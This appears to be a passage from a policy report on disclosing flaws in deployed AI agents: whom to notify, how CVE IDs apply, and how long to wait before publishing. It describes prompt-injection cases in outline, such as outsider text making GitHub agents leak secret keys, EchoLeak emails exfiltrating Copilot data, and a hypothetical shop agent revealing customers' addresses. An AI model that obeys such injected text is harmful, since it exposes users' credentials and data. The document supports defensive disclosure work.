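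It is unclear how much McDonald's involvement mattered. McDonald's said it had required Paradox.ai to deal with the problem immediately, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, but Paradox.ai might have acted just as quickly without that pressure. Still, with no proper address for either company, writing to both gave the report two chances of reaching someone who understood it, and McDonald's could threaten to take its business elsewhere.

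The researchers had no reason to notify a model provider, because the two flaws they found were ordinary mistakes in Paradox.ai's password and access controls rather than in a language model. They also tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset responses.

Paradox.ai told its clients in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), posted on 9 July, that the researchers had downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained candidates' personal details, and that most records in the system contained no such details. Its logs showed no one else using the test account, which had been idle since 2019. If that is right, the other applicants needed to do little, but neither they nor Carroll and Curry could check it.

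Paradox.ai also said that the flaw had affected only one client, but its other clients may still have wanted to know more. Krebs on Security (2025) found that malware on a Paradox.ai developer's device had exposed hundreds of passwords in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large clients, including Pepsi, Lockheed Martin and Lowe's. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a stronger form of login since 2020. Although this separate problem doesn't show that the McHire flaw reached other clients, it suggests that a client such as Pepsi could have used news of the McHire flaw to ask whether it also had forgotten accounts with weak passwords.

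### When thousands of deployers share a flaw

McDonald's was easy to add to the list of recipients because it was one well-known deployer. A researcher who finds a flaw in a popular platform might consider notifying every company that runs it. Researchers have tried this with ordinary internet flaws, with modest results.

The most encouraging study followed Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues ran a notification experiment covering 150,000 still-vulnerable hosts. Operators who were notified patched at a rate nearly 50% higher than those who had not yet been notified. Heartbleed was already in the news, which probably helped.

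Stock and colleagues had more trouble reporting less famous flaws, as they described in *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016). They had a list of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites and sent nearly 36,000 reports, but only about 6% reached anyone. Owners who read the report fixed the flaw about 40% of the time. After a month, roughly three quarters of the sites were still exploitable. The main obstacle was therefore finding a working address, which Carroll and Curry also struggled to do.

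*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li et al., 2016) compared ways of sending vulnerability notices. Detailed messages sent directly to a network's registered contacts worked better than notices sent through national CERTs. Even so, most recipients took no action, and reminders didn't help. The weaker results through CERTs are some evidence against using a coordinator to reach many deployers, but we can infer little from them about how well a coordinator can bring two or three companies together.

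Notifying many companies also makes a leak more likely. If each organization that knows about a flaw independently has a 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organizations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3% for three organizations, 63% for 100, and 95% for 300. If each organization's chance is 0.1% instead, the figure for 300 is still about 26%. These numbers are illustrative, and real leaks aren't independent, but the example shows why a researcher shouldn't write to every shop on a platform before there is a fix.

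The platform vendor is in a much better position to do this, because it knows who its customers are and they have some reason to open its emails. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give an example involving Tableau Server, a data analysis product that customers run and update on their own machines. On 26 June 2025, the day it released a set of fixes, Salesforce emailed the administrators and security contacts of every active account. It listed the vulnerabilities publicly about a month later, so customers had a chance to install the update first.

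A vendor can also protect deployers without explaining a particular attack to them. In August 2025 Salesforce changed several standard Agentforce actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password, so that the agent would ask for confirmation first. It described this as a general precaution against prompt injection. Salesforce could change only its own standard actions, so it recommended that customers add the same step to any actions they had built. If the furniture shop had written its own refund tool, only the shop could add the confirmation step.

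A platform vendor can sometimes act even when another company is at fault. After a security incident involving Drift, an app made by Salesloft, Salesforce disabled the app's connection to its platform, although it said the problem did not come from a vulnerability in the core platform. A researcher who can't reach the maker of a faulty component may therefore still get help from the vendor of the platform it connects to.

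### Sending one report to several companies

When a flaw does concern several companies, the researcher may have to fill in a different form for each. *FLARE-AI*, a paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a tool they built to reduce this work. They began with the 12 reporting systems mentioned earlier, which belong to AI developers, coordinators and public databases of AI incidents. The systems' forms range from 7 fields, in OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, to 53, in the form from MITRE's ATLAS project on attacks against AI.

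Only 3 of the 12 systems let reporters remain anonymous: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Nine have a route to public disclosure. Eight have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organizations, but the team found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability.

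Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including AI developers, universities, coordinators and bounty platforms. Many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed. Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Developers in particular need to know how the reporter reached a model, for instance through the developer's own website or inside another company's product, but most forms collect little beyond the model's name. In the furniture shop example, such a form would leave out that a retailer and a platform vendor are involved.

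Someone using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can itself be illegal, so answering yes to the last question stops the submission and displays guidance on which authorities to contact. The other two answers determine which of four types the report belongs to and which fields appear next. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30.

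The tool then produces a file in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The reporter can download the file and send it personally, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the report's contents, such as the developer of a model the report names. It then delivers the report to each chosen recipient through a direct connection to their systems or by email to their official address. By default, the server keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that would be very attractive to attackers.

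FLARE-AI does less for deployers. It can't deliver a report to a furniture shop that has nowhere to receive one, so the researcher still has to find a person there, though the downloaded file saves some rewriting. The team consulted 32 organizations, none of them a retailer, bank or airline. Longpre and colleagues defer work on flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, for example from a model to the products that depend on it. Such flaws make up a large share of those in deployed agents. They have also not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

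Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, propose an independent clearinghouse for reports of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with harmful requests that its safeguards should block. The clearinghouse would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, grade them against a common standard, and notify all the affected AI developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the developers, and release statistics on how long fixes took.

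They argue that a researcher who joins one developer's bounty program may not be free to warn another. They think the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs leave this unclear, even when the same jailbreak works on both companies' models. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is an exception, because it explicitly allows researchers to tell other affected vendors. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 with evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

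The proposal would be harder to apply to deployed agents. There are few leading AI developers, so a clearinghouse could maintain a relationship with each. There are far more platforms and even more deployers, most of which would never have heard of the clearinghouse. It is also unclear who would pay the bounty for a mistake in one shop's settings. For agents, the most useful service might be working out who is responsible for a flaw, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't emphasize. A neutral body could ask the retailer and the platform vendor to compare their logs, which an outside researcher can't do.

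### Where to send the retailer report

Researchers will often be unsure which company is at fault. If they can tell which platform the shop uses, the best default is to write to the retailer and the platform vendor at the same time, as Carroll and Curry did, and to tell each that the other has the report. This adds only one organization to the embargo and makes it harder for either company to set the report aside on the assumption that the other is dealing with it. If researchers can't identify the platform, they can report to the retailer and ask it to forward the technical details to its supplier.

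Suppose, though, that the researcher has good evidence that the model is at fault, because tests in a private account, with no shop involved, show that it obeys a certain kind of injected text far more often than comparable models do. The researcher should report this to the model provider, and to other providers if their models behave the same way, which is the situation FLARE-AI handles best. The researcher should also tell the retailer that its agent gave out a stranger's address, so that the retailer can restrict the order search without waiting for the provider. The platform vendor is worth telling if it could add a restriction for every shop at once.

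Now suppose the platform is at fault because its search tool never checks who is asking. The platform vendor needs the full details, and it should warn the other shops when it has a fix or a safe setting to offer. The researcher can tell the retailer that its agent is exposing other customers' orders and that it should disconnect the search tool, without explaining how the same attack would work elsewhere. The researcher doesn't need to notify the model provider. If the vendor doesn't respond, the researcher should contact CERT/CC next rather than email several hundred shops, most of which would ignore the message.

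In the last variant, the retailer's administrator has removed the platform's default search limit despite a clear warning. Only the retailer can restore the limit, so only the retailer needs the report. If the researcher finds the same mistake at several retailers, the researcher should also tell the platform vendor, because the warning evidently isn't working, but the vendor doesn't need the retailers' names.

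A missing security contact is a bigger problem here because only the shop can repair its settings. The researcher can try the privacy contact on the shop's website, then a named manager, then the national CERT. If none of them answers, the researcher can go back to the platform vendor, this time naming the shop. The vendor has an account manager or at least a billing address for the shop, and may be able to suspend the search tool.

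## When an agent flaw gets a CVE identifier

Suppose the furniture shop's platform vendor has confirmed that its search tool never checks who is asking. Someone now has to decide whether the flaw gets a CVE ID. Hundreds of other shops run the same platform, and no researcher is going to email them all, so the ID may be how they learn about the flaw.

### What an ID does for a deployer

Many companies run a scanner, a program that lists the software on their machines and compares names and versions with published CVE records. If a shop runs the platform on its own server and the vendor has published a record, the scanner can flag the server even if nobody at the shop follows security news. The staff can then look up the advisory, track the repair under the same ID, and later show an insurer that they made it. Without an ID, the scanner will probably find nothing, and the shop can't tell from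 that result whether the platform has a flaw.

When a flaw gets an ID, someone must also publish information about it. Under the CVE Program's rules, a record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type of vulnerability if the CNA can determine it, and link to a public page about the vulnerability. A vendor that assigns its own IDs must let anyone read its advisories without a login. A vendor that would rather fix a flaw quietly therefore has a reason not to assign an ID.

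An ID can also lead to a deadline for US federal agencies. CISA keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have used and lists them by CVE ID, so an agent flaw without an ID can't enter the catalog, even if attackers are already using it. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA recommends that agencies work out within two hours of a new entry whether it falls under one of the shorter deadlines. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, counted eleven entries that CISA added between 24 and 27 August. Agencies had three days to deal with six of them and fourteen days for the rest.

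All this depends on the CVE record being accurate, and the vendor often writes it. In an example from *Policy Pulse*, Citrix, which makes networking software, described a vulnerability in June 2026 as a way to knock systems offline. In August the research firm watchTowr showed that attackers could use it to run their own code without logging in. By then, anyone who had relied on Citrix's description to set priorities had underrated the problem for several weeks.

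### Who assigns the ID

CVE assignment follows a "right of first refusal", which means that whoever wants an ID must first ask the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier. For the furniture shop's platform, that is the platform vendor, if it is a CNA. If it isn't, the researcher can look for another CNA whose scope fits, such as a coordinator, research group or bounty company. CNAs of last resort have broader scopes. One is MITRE, the CVE program's secretariat.

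The process after a vendor refuses to assign an ID depends on whether the vulnerability is already public. Suppose a researcher publishes it and asks the vendor for an ID at the same time. If the vendor refuses or hasn't answered after 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organization that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root finds that there is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The ID should therefore exist within six days of publication if the Root learns of the refusal immediately.

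No such timetable applies before publication. If the vendor decides there is no vulnerability, the researcher has to go through the dispute process. If the vendor accepts the vulnerability but won't assign an ID, a requester that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope may assign one or ask a CNA of last resort to do it. Most independent researchers aren't CNAs, so they have more leverage over the ID once they have published. This gives them some incentive to publish sooner, although the system tries to encourage patience.

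Since 25 August 2026, version 4.2.0 of the rules has required a CNA to offer a way to request an ID without accepting terms that restrict the activities needed to assign it and publish the record. This prevents CNAs from using such terms to stall. For example, a vendor that accepts requests only through a confidential reporting program may lose its right of first refusal.

Agents complicate the question of which CNA decides first because they contain other companies' products. Under rule 4.2.16.6, a supplier CNA that learns of a vulnerability in an upstream dependency must notify that dependency's supplier and, if that supplier is a CNA, let it decide first. This works well if the platform's faulty part is a connector that another firm wrote, but less well if the platform vendor argues that the real fault lies in the language model. The vendor would then defer to the model provider, which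 might answer that susceptibility to prompt injection is an inherent limitation and not a vulnerability. Both companies would have followed a defensible reading of the rules, and the shops would have no CVE ID. This can be avoided because the missing permission check is in the platform's own code, so the platform vendor has no reason to defer to the model provider.

### Which flaws should get one

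A CNA should assign an ID when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the vulnerability is or will be public, and the product is within its scope. It shouldn't wait for a fix (rule 4.2.7). Under rule 4.2.2.2, the most important one for deployers, CNAs should both disclose a vulnerability and give it an ID if it could cause significant harm or "requires action or risk assessment by parties other than the CNA or Supplier". An update that shops have to install clearly counts as action. Searching old records for signs of an attack seems to count as risk assessment, even if the vendor has already fixed everything.

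A CNA can decline to follow this recommendation, but Rule 4.2.3 is mandatory. It prohibits CNAs from using the type of technology as the sole basis for a decision, and its examples include cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning. A platform vendor can't refuse an ID just because its product is an AI agent or runs on the vendor's own servers. The vendor needs another reason, such as the lack of any security impact.

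Under Rule 4.2.10, CNAs should not assign IDs to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available, which excludes many deployed agents. An agent that a bank built for its own staff is clearly excluded. The furniture shop's agent is a harder case, because any shopper can talk to it but nobody else can buy or install it. If the shop wrote the agent itself, an ID wouldn't achieve much anyway, because there is no other deployer to warn, and the shop's customers, who need to know about the flaw, don't run vulnerability scanners.

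### One flaw or many

Suppose three competing platforms use the same language model, and on each of them an attacker can obtain other customers' addresses by leaving text in a delivery note. If all three contained the same faulty connector, they would share one CVE ID, because the rules give shared code a single ID. But suppose the three companies wrote their platforms separately, with only the model in common.

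Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use the functionality of another product. The CNA must assign each known vulnerable product its own ID if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and a single ID for all of them if there isn't. If the CNA can't tell, it should assign separate IDs. So whether the three platforms get one ID or three depends on whether there is a secure way to use a language model.

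If David C's doubts about models are justified, there may be no secure way to use one, at least if "secure" means that the model never obeys hostile text it reads. In that case, a single ID would cover all three platforms and every other agent built on that model that reads untrusted text and has the same problem. The record could never list a fixed version, so scanners would flag all those agents indefinitely. Deployers would learn to ignore the warning, including those whose agents could do real damage.

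The more sensible reading is that the finished agent has to be safe even when the model obeys the attacker. A platform can achieve this for order searches by using ordinary code outside the model to limit each search to the logged-in customer. Since a secure way of using the model exists and the three platforms failed to use it, each gets its own ID. This reading also fits the wording better, because the rule depends on whether there is a secure way of *using* the functionality, which doesn't require a perfectly reliable model.

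Adversa AI, a security firm, made a similar argument about a prompt injection method it published in August 2026. The method worked against products from both xAI and Google, though by August it worked less often against Google's. *Policy Pulse* quotes the researchers as saying that every control that limits the attack "sits in the harness around the agent". If so, each company could protect its own product without a better model, so the two products would need separate CVE IDs.

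Some cases remain hard. A shop might want an agent that reads messages from anyone and pays refunds of any size without approval. The platform could make that safe only by adding an approval step, which removes the feature the shop wanted. Almost any product can be used securely if its owner gives up enough functionality, so CNAs have to judge how much is reasonable to give up. CNAs are told to assign separate IDs when in doubt, so each deployer at least gets a record that names a product it recognizes.

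### Comment and Control

Programmers use GitHub to store code and propose changes to each other's projects. Its Actions service runs automated jobs when, for example, someone proposes a change, and several companies offer AI agents that work inside those jobs. On 15 April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that worked against three of these agents. He had first found it in Anthropic's agent, then tested the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

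The agents read text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed change, while they have access to the project's secret keys. Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) showed that an outsider could use such text to make each agent reveal the keys. The title plays on "command and control", the servers that attackers normally use to direct hijacked machines. This attack didn't need those servers because it ran entirely inside GitHub.

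| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Response to the report | Rated it critical | Accepted it | Closed it, then reopened it |
| Known change | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | Added protective wording to the agent's instructions | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
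| CVE ID or advisory at publication | None | None | None |

*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the companies handled the reports. Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the method could also expose more sensitive data, and he showed that it could. In November the company paid him and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 on a ten-point scale. GitHub at first called the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then sent further evidence from GitHub's own software that GitHub had designed protections against this kind of leak, and GitHub paid him in March 2026.

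None of the three companies answered the questions Lyons sent for the article. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of them had issued an advisory or a CVE ID. Guan told Lyons that he knew some users had pinned the software to a vulnerable version, and complained that they "may never know they are vulnerable". Developers pin versions so that an update can't break anything unexpectedly, and they rely on advisories to learn when to upgrade.

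The companies haven't publicly explained the lack of IDs, but their replies to Guan suggest what they might argue. Anthropic could say that users had run its agent in a way it wasn't built for, since it told Guan that the agent was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its documentation now advises using the agent only on proposed changes from trusted people, and recommends a setting that requires a project's maintainers to approve jobs for outside contributors. GitHub could say that the report contained nothing new, since it described its own problem as "a previously identified architectural limitation".

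Neither argument is a very convincing reason to withhold an ID. Anthropic rated the issue critical, at 9.4, so it can't easily deny that the issue is a vulnerability. Users also have to turn on Anthropic's recommended setting themselves, which is the kind of action by other parties that rule 4.2.2.2 describes. A flaw that GitHub already knew about is still a vulnerability, and GitHub had had longer to warn people about it.

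The companies have a better argument about how many users were at risk. Guan notes that GitHub does not, by default, give secret keys to jobs started by changes from outsiders' copies of a project, though some projects override this. The Copilot attack also needed a member of the project to assign the task to the agent, although the attacker could hide the malicious part from that person. Many projects that used these agents were probably safe, but maintainers can only check whether theirs was if somebody tells them to look.

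The repairs were also partial. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Google's added wording left the agent with the same tools as before. He said that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle, though he hadn't attempted a complete attack after the change. If he is right, an update alone won't protect users, and they need to narrow the agent's access themselves. CNAs may treat the flaw that remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, but that flaw is easier to describe if the original has an ID.

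Comment and Control probably needs three IDs under rule 4.2.14. Guan writes that these agents need secrets and must read outsiders' text, and that these requirements directly conflict. But he also recommends giving each agent only the tools and keys its task requires, so he evidently thinks a safer design is possible. The three products come from different companies, and each needs its own fix. A single ID for "prompt injection on GitHub" would leave each agent's users unsure what to change.

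A flaw could get a CVE ID even if it involved prompt injection. In August 2025, Microsoft had assigned CVE-2025-53773 to a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio that allowed code to be run on a developer's machine through prompt injection. Once Guan had published, anyone could also have asked for IDs and relied on the 72-hour limits if the companies refused or didn't answer. An earlier version of the rules was in force then, but neither those limits nor rule 4.2.2.2 appears in the list of later changes.

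*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. In April, it would have had to ask another CNA for an ID. If its scope covers its own products, as is usual for suppliers, it now makes the first decision on flaws in its agents. That should make assignment faster when Anthropic wants an ID, but it also lets the company whose product is at fault decide first whether the flaw enters the public record.

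### EchoLeak and the Copilot audit log

Two cases from 2025 show that a vendor can treat flaws in the same product differently. Both concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers have no software to update when Microsoft fixes a flaw.

EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, meant that an attacker's email could later cause Copilot to leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and assigned it CVE-2025-32711. The company said that customers didn't need to do anything and that it knew of no attacks. The identifier gave security teams a common way to refer to the flaw, even though it had already been fixed.

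The second flaw affected the audit log, the record that companies use to check who has opened which file. Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarize a file without the log showing that anyone had accessed it. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way. Korman reported the flaw in July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August. According to Korman, Microsoft told him that it would not assign a CVE identifier because it had rated the flaw "important", one level below critical. He says Microsoft also told him that it had no plans to notify customers.

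Both decisions match a policy Microsoft announced in 2024 to assign CVE IDs to critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even if customers have nothing to install. A severity threshold is easy to apply and limits the number of records, but it works badly here. Customers had little to do about EchoLeak, apart from perhaps checking for earlier attacks. But after the audit-log repair, any company that had relied on its logs in a lawsuit, a dismissal or a regulatory filing had reason to ask whether those logs were complete. Microsoft couldn't answer that for them because it didn't know what they had used the logs to prove.

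Rule 4.2.2.2 would have been a better guide than the severity rating, because it recommends disclosure and a CVE ID when other parties need to assess their risk. The difference matters for agents generally because many act on behalf of staff, and a company that can't reconstruct what its agent did will struggle to investigate anything else that goes wrong.

### What the CVE system leaves out

Even if every CNA followed the recommendations, many agent flaws would have no ID. On 25 August 2026, CISA issued guidance on its directive about how quickly federal agencies must fix vulnerabilities. According to *Policy Pulse*, CISA acknowledged there that the CVE Program "is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities". It described the exclusions as an important feature of the numbering rules that helps keep the system usable.

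CISA named two kinds of problem that may not qualify for a CVE identifier: vulnerabilities in web applications, which are often unique configurations of one service, and exploitable configurations of the systems that manage logins and identities. CISA says agencies should still repair the web vulnerabilities. At the furniture shop, a search tool that the administrator has opened too widely resembles the first kind, and an agent account with far more access than it needs resembles the second. Both are very common ways for an agent to become dangerous.

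CISA's statement that some vulnerabilities have no CVE ID is useful to researchers, because some companies treat a missing ID as evidence that a report doesn't matter. It is less useful to deployers, because a retailer that reads it still doesn't know which of those vulnerabilities affect its agent. To find out, the retailer needs a vendor that contacts customers directly, or its own tests.

In October 2025, the CVE Program's AI Working Group presented a draft playbook to the program's board. The playbook would help organizations that release AI products decide when a vulnerability should get an ID, according to the board's minutes (CVE Board, 2025). It covered problems including prompt injection and attacks that use malicious model files. The working group stressed that most problems arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves, which supports the reading of rule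 4.2.14 that gives each platform its own ID. Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and broadly supported adding worked examples of assignments to the CVE website.

It is unclear whether the working group has finished the playbook. The minutes of the CVE Board (2026) for 19 August, more than ten months later, don't mention it. The board spent part of that meeting on the growing number of vulnerabilities that AI systems find in other software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE IDs to the vulnerabilities their models find. The board confirmed that the pilot works within the existing rules and asked a small group to look at duplicate findings, credit and the scope of each CNA.

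The pilot may help to process large numbers of ordinary bugs, but it does not help a platform vendor decide whether its own agent's behavior should get a CVE ID. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) show a similar emphasis at the program's July 2026 forum on AI, which the organizers built around the effects of vulnerability information moving faster and in greater volume. That problem is urgent, so it would be understandable if the playbook had been delayed. But vendors are making these decisions now, and a few published examples, even disputed ones, would give researchers precedents to cite.

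### Should a repaired hosted flaw get an ID?

Many agent platforms are hosted, which means they run on the vendor's servers. If the furniture shop's platform is hosted, the vendor can add the missing permission check and protect every shop overnight. The shops have nothing to install, so it isn't obvious what a CVE ID would add.

The CVE Program's rules allow identifiers for flaws in agents that are offered only as hosted services. A record that covers only hosted products must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", so the program evidently expects such records. Some vendors also plan for them. In its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) says it assigns IDs to security issues that outsiders report in its products and services, but not to flaws that its usual internal security processes uncover. A flaw reported by an outsider could therefore get an ID while an equally serious flaw in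 the same service gets none because an employee found it.

The main argument against assigning an ID is that there are already too many CVEs. Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. A shop's scanner can't inspect the vendor's servers, so it could at most use a CVE record for a hosted agent to show staff an alert about a flaw they can't fix. Security staff who see many such alerts may start to miss important ones.

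Some CVEs describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake CVEs had still reached the US government's official vulnerability database. CISA has set out a framework for better CVE data, according to *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026).

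The fake records are a weak argument against giving CVE identifiers to flaws in hosted services, though. Nobody had properly confirmed that the vulnerabilities in those records existed, and there is much less doubt about a flaw that a vendor has reproduced and repaired in its own service. The volume of records is a more serious objection. The hosted-service tag partly addresses this, because a scanner can use it to hide hosted-service records from the staff who install updates and show them to whoever reviews suppliers.

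A vendor might also worry that assigning CVE IDs will make it look bad. If one platform has forty IDs and its competitor has none, a furniture shop choosing between them may pick the competitor, even if the competitor just doesn't disclose its flaws. This puts the more honest company at a disadvantage. The disadvantage would shrink if more vendors assigned IDs under the same conditions, which is an argument for a clear common rule rather than letting each vendor choose its own threshold.

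The best argument for a CVE identifier is that a fix protects customers only from future attacks. As with SalesBleed, the shop may also need to look for earlier attacks, and perhaps tell customers or notify a regulator, and it can't start until it knows what happened and when.

An ID also helps people refer to the flaw later. If another researcher gets around the new permission check after six months, they can cite the ID to say that the earlier repair was incomplete, and the shops can see that the two reports are connected. Names such as EchoLeak also help, but researchers give catchy names mainly to flaws they expect to attract attention, and one name may cover several weaknesses.

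A reasonable rule would be for the vendor to assign a CVE ID if, before the repair, an outsider could have reached customers' data, acted in their name or made their logs unreliable. That would cover EchoLeak, the audit-log flaw and the furniture platform's missing permission check, but not a bug like the self-XSS in Eurostar's chat window. The vendor could add the dates of exposure to the record, since the CVE rules allow dates as well as version numbers, and say in its advisory whether it had checked its logs for earlier attacks.

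A vendor with complete logs can sometimes establish that nobody used the flaw, which leaves customers with nothing to assess. But customers would be taking the vendor's word for it, and a bank may have a legal duty to make its own assessment. The vendor should also email its customers, because a small furniture shop is unlikely to check CVE records for a service that its scanner can't see.

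## How long to wait before publishing

An advisory or a CVE record makes a flaw public, so somebody has to choose when to publish it. Suppose a researcher reports the missing permission check in the furniture shop's platform on 1 March. If they publish on 2 March, attackers can start collecting addresses before the platform vendor has confirmed the problem. If they are still waiting in December, anyone who found the flaw independently has had nine months to use it against shops that don't know about it.

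Waiting to publish is worthwhile as long as somebody is using the time to reduce the danger. The researcher usually can't see whether the vendor is doing that, and the vendor has some reason to go slowly, since it pays for the engineers while the shops' customers bear most of the risk. A publication deadline in the first email gives the vendor a reason to start and protects it from a researcher who loses patience after a week. If the vendor never answers, the researcher can't negotiate a publication date, so only the deadline ends the embargo.

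### The standard deadlines

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. In its advice to vendors, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them, so the period runs even if the vendor never sees the email. If CERT/CC had sent the first email to Eurostar on 11 June 2025, the period would have ended on 26 July, five days before Pen Test Partners learned that Eurostar had no record of the report. CERT/CC would probably have agreed to a later date, because it allows some negotiation.

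CERT/CC (2000) introduced its 45-day rule on 9 October, and people immediately complained that it was too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC now answers that 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet, so a shorter limit wouldn't produce faster repairs.

Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors longer. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes the details that day, unless the vendor has asked for a grace period and will have the patch ready within 14 more days.

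In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it. Each notice names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial addresses what Willis, who announced it, calls the "upstream patch gap", in which one company has finished a fix but the companies that build on its product haven't passed it on to users. The trial was still running in November 2026.

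| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 45 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| After a timely patch | No fixed interval | Details follow 30 days later | Any published patch counts as disclosure |
| If attackers are using the flaw | Probably sooner | 7 days | 7 days |
| Extensions | Negotiable | Up to 14 days for a patch that is nearly ready | None |

The last column comes from the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a security firm that allows the longest period of the three but is strictest about keeping to it. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline by default for flaws it finds in other companies' software. Companies that receive reports can also propose a period. CISA and its partners suggest in their 2026 guidance that disclosure policies state an embargo period, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated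 Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

The 2025 trial suits agents in one respect, because a platform vendor's customers often have to act after the vendor does. A shop that knew its platform had an unfixed flaw, and when the details would be published, could plan to have someone available that week. But the announcement may also reveal more than it would for a phone chip. Anyone can test a public chatbot by typing into it, so an attacker who read "a flaw in this platform's order search" would know roughly what to try. An early notice about an agent should probably name the product but not the affected feature.

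### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

The best-known statistical evidence is Arora and colleagues' *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), which used data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is the effect of actually publishing, and threatening to publish could have a smaller effect. The study also predates hosted agents by more than a decade.

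Project Zero's experience is more direct evidence about the threat. Before adopting deadlines, its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for over ten years. Many fixes took more than six months and some bugs were never fixed, according to the team's FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated). By July 2025 the team had 1,927 reports from the period when it offered grace extensions. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, and the team disclosed the remaining 60 without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

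These figures have no comparison group, and vendors may have been getting faster anyway. Project Zero is also part of Google and has a reputation for publishing on time. A student who gives a furniture shop 90 days has much less leverage, but still more than if they set no deadline.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public tracker for the trial, has more recent figures. On 3 November 2026 it listed fix times for 57 of the year's reports, with a median of 42 days and a maximum of 101. These figures exclude more than 40 reports that were still within their deadline, some of which will take a long time to fix. Six more reports had passed the deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Android or Google's own Pixel phones. The oldest had been open for 231 days. A deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a fix, even when the finder and the vendor work for the same company.

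Publishing an unfixed flaw could also harm users. Project Zero argues that publishing makes little difference in practice, because the team usually publishes only one of the several flaws an attack needs, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way in. But the team acknowledges that attackers who do reuse published bugs prefer those that need little extra work, such as design and logic flaws.

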